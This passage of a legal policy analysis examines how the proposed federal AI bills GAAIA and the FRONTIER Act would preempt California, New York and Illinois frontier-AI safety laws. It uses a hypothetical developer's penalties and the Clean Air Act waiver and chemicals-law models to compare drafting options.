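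California would answer that the heading and the clause both use the word "development", which the draft defines as what happens before deployment. Merrow had been selling this model for almost six months when thieves stole the weights, and the duty to report arose from an injury at a hospital. Filing the report does not require Merrow to train, test or release anything differently. California could also cite the FAQ from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, which describes developers reporting incidents to "federal and state regulators". It would be odd for GAAIA to forbid a state to ask for a report that its sponsor expected the state to receive.

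That last point is weaker than it looks, because the FAQ may refer to reports that would go to the states under the federal act itself. California still has the better case without it, because the definition of development is in the statute's text and the heading is not.

The result could change if Merrow had not yet released the model. A theft during training would fall within what GAAIA calls development, and in reporting it Merrow would tell California how it protects a model while building it. A court could then hold that federal law preempts the reporting duty for unreleased models but not for released ones.

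### Illinois's audit under the FRONTIER Act

Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, a year before the FRONTIER Act becomes law in this example, but developers do not have to hire auditors until January 2028. Whether the section applies to Merrow therefore depends on whether an obligation is "new" when it is enacted or when developers must comply with it.

Illinois would argue that a law imposes an obligation when the legislature passes it and sets a date for compliance. Developers had almost 18 months to prepare, and nothing about the duty changed in January 2028. The timing of the bill also supports Illinois, because the sponsors introduced it 17 days after the governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it does not mention SB 315.

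Merrow would reply that "new" describes the obligations, not the law that imposes them. On July 1, 2027, Illinois did not require any developer to have an audit, and no attorney general could have sued for one. The bill also dates obligations separately. When the Under Secretary raises a size threshold, the change applies only to "obligations arising on or after" its effective date. By the same logic, Illinois's audit obligation arose in 2028.

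Illinois could respond that if a duty is new each time it arises, then every recurring duty is new, including incident reports and yearly audits. The word "new" would then exclude nothing. Merrow can avoid that result by arguing that a duty is new only if it first bound anyone after the federal act passed. Under that reading, California's and New York's reporting duties would be old, and Illinois's audit would be new.

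This is the closest of the disputes over "new", and Merrow has a better chance here than it would against California's framework, which has bound developers since 2026. But Illinois's framework duty also started in January 2028, so a court that accepted Merrow's reading might reach the awkward result of striking that duty down while upholding nearly identical ones in the other two states. A court that applies the presumption against preemption should side with Illinois.

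If Merrow won, it would still need the two outside reviews that the federal act requires of a company its size. But Illinois could no longer require a check of Merrow's compliance with the state's requirements, or fine the company for skipping it.

### How a facial reading changes the results

A court that reads facially looks at what the state law names, which helps the states most under GAAIA:

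- **Following the framework.** The rule only tells a company to do what it promised, and it names no step in training a model. On a facial reading it survives. On a functional reading, Merrow can argue that enforcing its promises about thresholds and release decisions controls how it develops models. The promise it actually broke concerned a model already on sale, so even a functional court might let California fine it.
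- **Model report.** Most of its contents, such as the release date and intended uses, describe a product. They survive on a facial reading. The summaries of risk assessments remain in dispute because the state laws name those tests, and Merrow ran them before release.
- **Incident reports.** These name thefts and injuries, not training, so a facial reading removes most of the doubt.

The requirement to publish a framework is preempted either way because the framework must cover deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Part of the audit requirement would survive if the incident and model reports did, because Illinois's auditor could still check whether Merrow had filed them.

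A facial reading changes less under the FRONTIER Act. The duty to follow the framework survives because it requires Merrow to keep its promises, not to disclose them. A court taking a functional approach might decide that California cannot punish Merrow for breaking a promise that the state could no longer make it publish. Registration also survives on a facial reading, since a list of owners and addresses contains nothing about catastrophic risk. A functional court would ask whether Merrow could lawfully train a model without filing. If it could not, the filing would start to resemble an approval, which the clause covers.

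Under either reading, it is unclear whether "new" refers to when a duty began or to what it adds. Five of the seven disputed results under the FRONTIER Act depend on that term, so the sponsors could clarify the bill more by replacing the word than by specifying how courts should read the rest.

### The maximum penalties

Suppose Merrow filed all its incident reports late, on day 43, and also waited until then to send Commerce its response to the IVO. It had also violated its framework for the 60 days before the theft. The states and the federal texts have different rules for counting these violations.

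Under section 4 of the FRONTIER Act, each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day it continues is a separate violation. Section 5 applies the same rule to top-tier companies' duties in connection with their IVOs. GAAIA also counts violations by the day. The state laws set a maximum per violation, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that they do not clearly cap the fine for a continuing violation at $1 million a day. The table treats each breach as a single violation of state law and assumes Merrow has a clean record.

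| Breach | California | New York | Illinois | GAAIA | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule dropped for 60 days | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Incident report filed on day 43 | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million | $28 million (28 days late) | $40 million (40 days late) |
| IVO response filed on day 43 | None | None | None | Not included | $10 million (10 days late) |
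| Total | $2 million | $4 million | $4 million | $88 million | $110 million |

New York and Illinois allow a larger fine for the late report because it is Merrow's second violation there. If a court struck down the duty to follow the framework, the late report would become the first violation, and the maximum fine for it would drop to $1 million in each state.

Merrow's total exposure under the four positions is:

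- **No federal statute:** $10 million, all of it to the states.
- **GAAIA:** $88 million if both disputed state duties fall, and $98 million if both survive.
- **FRONTIER Act as introduced:** between $110 million and $120 million.
- **November revision:** between $113 million and $120 million if it keeps the July deadlines and penalties, because the state fines for breaking the framework would survive.

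If nobody had been hurt, Merrow would have owed the states no incident report, and the state fines would have fallen to $3 million in total, while the federal maximums would have stayed the same. Regardless of which state duties survive preemption, a federal statute would expose Merrow to far larger fines than it faces now.

State attorneys general could also sue for fines under the FRONTIER Act. The bill caps fines per violation, not per plaintiff, so three attorneys general should not be able to collect $110 million each. It does not explain how they would divide the money.

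The state figures depend heavily on how a court counts violations. If it treated each day as a separate violation, California could seek $78 million for 78 days. New York and Illinois could each seek $268 million, which is $1 million for the first day and $3 million for each of the next 89. The three states' combined maximum would rise from $10 million to $614 million, well above the federal maximum. Merrow would have the better argument against daily counting, because a legislature that wants daily fines can write them into the law, as the sponsors of both federal texts did.

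## Writing a preemption clause, and a state law that can survive one

Anyone who drafts a federal preemption clause faces six choices: whether older state laws survive (the question behind the dispute over "new"), whether the federal standard is a floor or a ceiling, how to describe the displaced state laws, who can enforce the clause, how long it lasts, and whether an agency can make exceptions.

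### Floor or ceiling

On March 20, 2026, the White House published recommendations asking Congress to set a ceiling on state AI regulation by preempting laws the administration considers unduly burdensome. According to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026), states would keep certain generally applicable laws and their authority over infrastructure and their own purchasing and use of AI. The White House also advises against creating a new AI regulator and prefers to rely on existing agencies and industry standards, so the federal rules that replaced the state ones would probably be light.

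Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported that technology companies and venture capitalists praised the White House proposal, while lawmakers in states with AI laws criticized it. A single rulebook is cheaper for technology companies to follow. In May 2025, 40 state attorneys general from both parties objected to broad preemption, urging Congress to reject the ten-year moratorium partly because it offered no federal rules to replace the state ones.

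Alvarez (2025) makes the fullest case for state authority in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute. She argues that states act sooner than Congress and that their different approaches show which rules work. Utah, for example, lets companies test AI products under state monitoring, while Colorado and California have imposed broader duties. She wants Congress to prohibit the most dangerous uses of AI and let states go further. She concedes that small companies' complaints about compliance costs may have some basis, but notes that large technology companies have often opposed federal privacy bills that would have given them a single standard. That criticism of large companies is fair, but it doesn't help small companies that have to follow several state laws.

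Bullock takes a position between these two. He supports a ceiling, but only on subjects that Congress itself regulates. If Congress created a federal audit, for example, it would displace state auditing rules. He thinks this exchange would lead most AI safety advocates, and many child safety advocates, to support GAAIA or at least stop opposing it. He worries about broader preemption because states pass AI laws much more easily than Congress does, so a weak federal law might stay in place for years after the technology had outgrown it. The FRONTIER Act comes close to his proposal because its three subjects are the ones he named.

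### The subject, the date and the right to sue

A general phrase protects companies against state rules that nobody anticipated, but judges have to work out its limits. The limits of the 2025 moratorium were very unclear. It barred state laws that would "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI but allowed laws that would "facilitate" it. Utah's testing program both regulates and facilitates AI, because it relaxes some rules for companies that agree to be monitored. Alvarez adds that the moratorium's definition of an AI system could have covered almost any computer program.

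A list of subjects is more predictable, but a drafter can leave something out. The FRONTIER Act's list omits security for model weights, for example, so states could impose different security standards on the same company. Congress can fix an omission by amending the list, but courts may need a decade of cases to settle what a phrase like "relate to" means.

A cutoff date is the clearest way to determine which older state laws survive, as long as the drafter specifies whether a law must be enacted or in effect by then. If the FRONTIER Act preserved state laws "in effect" on January 2, 2027, the RAISE Act would qualify, but Illinois's audit duty, which starts a year later, might not. If it preserved laws "enacted" by that date, both would qualify.

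Congress must also decide who can sue to stop a state from enforcing a preempted law. The moratorium would have let private companies sue, which Alvarez warns could keep states in litigation for years. She also sees a problem with leaving enforcement to the federal government, because state legislators might hesitate to pass anything without its approval, and a new administration could take a different view of what was allowed. In *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Supremacy Clause gives nobody a right to sue and that Congress can block the usual suits for an injunction. A developer could still raise preemption as a defense if a state sued it, so limiting private suits would only delay a ruling.

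### The Clean Air Act's waiver

Congress can also let an agency make exceptions. The best-known example is in the Clean Air Act, which bars states from adopting "any standard relating to the control of emissions" from new cars. The EPA must waive the bar for any state that had its own standards before March 30, 1966, and only California did. Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) explains how the system works:

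1. California determines that its standards, taken together, protect health at least as well as the federal ones, and asks the EPA for a waiver.
2. The EPA publishes the request, holds a hearing and takes written comments.
3. The EPA must grant the waiver unless California's determination was arbitrary, California does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or the standards are inconsistent with the act's requirements for federal ones, such as giving carmakers enough time.
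4. Other states may then adopt California's standards, but only if they copy them exactly and give carmakers two years' notice.

Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia have copied at least some of California's standards, and with California they account for about 40 percent of new car registrations. By 2025 California had received more than 100 waivers. The EPA had refused only one, in 2008, and withdrawn only one, in 2019. Both waivers concerned greenhouse gases, and both times the agency reasoned that climate change was not a problem particular to California. Later administrations reversed both decisions.

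In 2025 Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate cancel an agency's rule by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. The EPA had long treated a waiver as a decision about one state, not a rule, including during Trump's first term, according to Jenner & Block's *California Vehicle Waiver* (2025). In February the agency changed its position and sent Congress three waivers, including the one that allowed California to end sales of new gas-powered cars by 2035. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on such questions, said that waivers were not rules, and the Senate parliamentarian reportedly agreed. Congress canceled all three anyway, and Trump signed the measures in June. California and other states sued, and the case is pending.

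In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, one of them from 2009 (Aber, Freedhoff and colleagues, 2026, *EPA Sends 4 More California Vehicle Emission Waivers to Congress*). On September 2 Beryl Howell, a federal judge in Washington, ordered the agency to undo that step, writing that it was asking her to "engage in Orwellian doublethink" (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). The administration appealed, and in November senior Senate Republicans asked the appeals court to overturn her ruling, arguing that she had interfered with Congress's control over its own procedures. By then the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote on the four waivers (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*).

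An AI version of California's Clean Air Act waiver could bar states from regulating frontier developers but require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to exempt any state that had enacted a frontier safety law by the end of 2026. California, New York and Illinois would qualify, and other states could copy one of their laws. Developers would then face at most four rulebooks, and the three states could still strengthen theirs. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), a federal appeals court rejected the argument that California's waiver unlawfully treats states unequally, an objection challengers might also raise here.

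The Clean Air Act's test of "compelling and extraordinary conditions" would work badly for AI. California earned its exception partly because of its smog, but a pandemic started with a model's help would threaten every state. An administration that disliked state AI laws could refuse every waiver on the ground that the risk isn't specific to one state, as the EPA did when it refused California a waiver for greenhouse gases. A better test would be whether the state law makes it harder to comply with the federal one.

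Waivers can also be slow. In January 2022, California asked for a waiver for its rules on nitrogen oxides from heavy trucks. It received the waiver in January 2025, and Congress canceled it that spring. Several generations of AI models can appear in three years. A drafter could set a short deadline after which the waiver takes effect automatically, and could specify that a waiver is not a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. Congress could still cancel a waiver by passing an ordinary law, but that would normally take 60 votes in the Senate.

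### The chemicals law

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) connects preemption to the EPA's own work. Since Congress amended it in 2016, states lose the power to restrict a chemical only as the agency examines it. The current text, in the U.S. Code, works in stages:

1. **Before a review.** States may restrict a chemical that the EPA has not addressed.
2. **During a review.** Once the EPA defines the scope of its evaluation of a high-priority chemical, states may not adopt new restrictions on it within that scope, but they may keep enforcing the ones they have. This pause ends when the EPA publishes its evaluation or misses its deadline, which is normally three years after it starts.
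3. **After a decision.** If the EPA finds that the chemical poses no unreasonable risk, or issues a rule to control the risk, most state restrictions on the chemical fall. They fall only for the hazards and uses that the agency examined.

A state can ask for an exemption from the pause, and the EPA must grant it if the state meets conditions such as showing that its concern rests on peer-reviewed science and that its rule would not unduly burden interstate commerce. If the agency does not answer within 110 days, the exemption takes effect ten days later. Exemptions after a final decision are harder to get and are at the EPA's discretion.

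Congress protected older state laws in two ways. A state may keep enforcing any restriction it imposed on a specific chemical before April 22, 2016. It may also take any action under a state law in effect on August 31, 2003, such as California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about substances that cause cancer. The EPA confirms in its *Frequent Questions on the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* that this second protection covers future regulations.

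A federal law could preserve New York's RAISE Act duties as they stood on a chosen date, or it could also preserve any requirements that the state's financial regulator added later. The second option could gradually undo the uniformity that developers had been promised.

Suppose Congress applied the rest of the system to AI, and the Under Secretary evaluated the risk that frontier models help people make biological weapons and required certain safeguards. States could no longer add their own safeguards against that risk, but they could still regulate the risk of cyberattacks, which the evaluation had not covered. This would avoid the hardest question under *Durnell*, the Roundup case, because the statute would limit preemption to the risks the agency had examined. A state rule against "unreasonable risk" of every kind would be harder to judge, because a court would have to separate the examined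 risks from the others.

The office would have to evaluate a type of danger or safeguard instead of a particular model, because a company may replace a model within months, while a chemical stays the same for as long as people use it. It would also have to work much faster than the EPA, which did not finish its first restriction based on one of the new risk evaluations until March 2024, when it banned the most common form of asbestos. A slow office would leave states free to regulate for years, so developers who wanted uniform rules would have a reason to lobby for a well-funded federal regulator.

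The pause would be useful if it lasted a few months, because states would not spend time writing rules that a federal decision was about to displace, but a three-year pause would be harmful. Under the chemicals law, an agency cannot extend the pause by stopping work on an evaluation, and an AI law would need the same protection.

The FRONTIER Act would displace state duties to disclose and report but leave states free to require safeguards. The chemicals law does nearly the opposite, displacing state restrictions but mostly letting states demand information that no federal rule requires. It also lets states copy a federal requirement, but not with harsher penalties than federal law sets. If a state has already fined a company, the EPA may add a fine only until the total reaches the federal maximum for that violation. A similar rule would limit the combined state and federal fines for a company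 like Merrow.

### What goes wrong with a three-year limit

GAAIA's bar on state laws would last three years, which gives Congress a reason to revisit the subject. A temporary bar also seems less drastic than a permanent one. But states would face an awkward decision about what to do in the meantime.

New York's office for the RAISE Act, for instance, would have few duties to enforce, though it might still collect registrations. If the state kept the office staffed, legislators would ask why they were paying for it. If it let the staff go, the law would come back into force with nobody able to enforce it. GAAIA's own transparency and auditing duties would lapse at the same time, so the federal government might be unprepared too.

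States could not easily prepare by passing new laws either. GAAIA forbids "establishing" a state law on model development as well as enforcing one. A legislature that wanted a rule to take effect the day after the bar ended might have to wait until that day to vote on it. It could argue that a law with no effect until then does not regulate anything yet, but a developer could challenge that argument in court.

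The states would also have to guess whether Congress would extend the bar. Alvarez cites the expiry date of the Internet Tax Freedom Act as an example of careful drafting, but Congress passed that ban in 1998 for three years, extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016. A state that expected the same to happen with AI would have little reason to keep an enforcement office open. Bullock thinks the larger loss would be the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when he expects the dangers to be greater and harder to deny.

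Congress could reduce these problems without giving up the limit. It could bar states only from enforcing their laws during the three years, so that they could still pass new laws and write the rules for them. It could also require a decision on any extension a year ahead. Or it could end the bar early if the federal office missed its deadlines, as the chemicals law does with its pause.

### What a state drafter can do

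A state drafter has fewer choices, and a court that looks at what a law does in practice would defeat some of them.

A severability clause helps only if the remaining duties make sense on their own. SB 53's duty to follow a framework might not survive if the duty to publish one is struck down. California could instead require developers to follow any safety framework they have published, including one required by federal law. Separating duties would still help under a functional reading, because that reading applies to one duty at a time. But a court using that reading might still strike down the duty to follow a published framework under GAAIA if the promise being enforced concerned training.

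**Duties on deployment.** Suppose Illinois required hospitals that use AI to maintain a way of treating patients when the system fails. A hospital can comply without asking the developer to change anything, so the duty should survive a functional reading. A rule requiring developers to cut off customers who use a model for cyberattacks should also survive, even though it applies to developers, because it concerns what they do after release. If Illinois instead banned the sale of any model not trained to refuse certain requests, GAAIA would preempt the ban under a functional reading, the same kind of reading that defeated California's ban on selling meat.

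**A stated purpose outside the federal subject** helped California in *Pacific Gas*, the nuclear case, where the Court accepted the state's economic explanation. Such a purpose helps much less against an express clause or a functional reading. In *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992), Illinois had licensed workers who handled hazardous waste, under laws meant to protect both the workers and the public. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that federal workplace safety law preempted the licensing requirements because they directly and substantially regulated workers' safety, even though they also served a second purpose.

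A state would do better to change what its law requires than to change the preamble. For example, it could require developers to disclose how much electricity their data centers will use, so that utilities can plan for it. That duty would fall outside the FRONTIER Act's three subjects even if the legislature never explained its reasons.

**Recognition of federal compliance.** SB 53 already recognizes federal compliance by letting California's Office of Emergency Services designate an equivalent federal standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) calls this a safe harbor, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that even a federal guidance document can qualify. The designated standard need not require any report to California. When California passed the law, OpenAI welcomed what it called "a critical path toward harmonization with the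 federal government", according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*.

The provision is narrower than that praise suggests. It covers only incident reports, so a developer would still owe California a framework and a model report, however similar the federal versions were. It also applies only if the office designates a standard. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates California law, though it could object to a fine on that ground under *Buckman*, the bone screw case.

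Two other parts of SB 53 reduce conflict with federal law. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider the thresholds in federal law, as Goodwin notes, though only the legislature can change the definitions. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer that redacts a document to comply with federal law must describe and justify the redaction, to the extent that the reason for it permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

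A state law that accepts federal reports still falls within an express clause that covers incident reporting. Accepting them would help the state most under the FRONTIER Act if a court agreed with developers that "new" means additional to the federal duties. A functional reading would then favor the state, because the developer would have no extra work to do. The state gets the full benefit only if its law accepts the federal report automatically, without waiting for an official to designate it.

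Automatic recognition would also preserve the state duty in case Congress repealed the federal requirement or let it expire. Developers would then have no federal report to rely on and would have to report to the state again, without a new vote by the legislature. SB 53 already works this way in part, because the office must withdraw a designation once the federal standard is no longer equivalent. GAAIA would prevent this for any duty within its ban, because it would not let a state keep such a law in effect.
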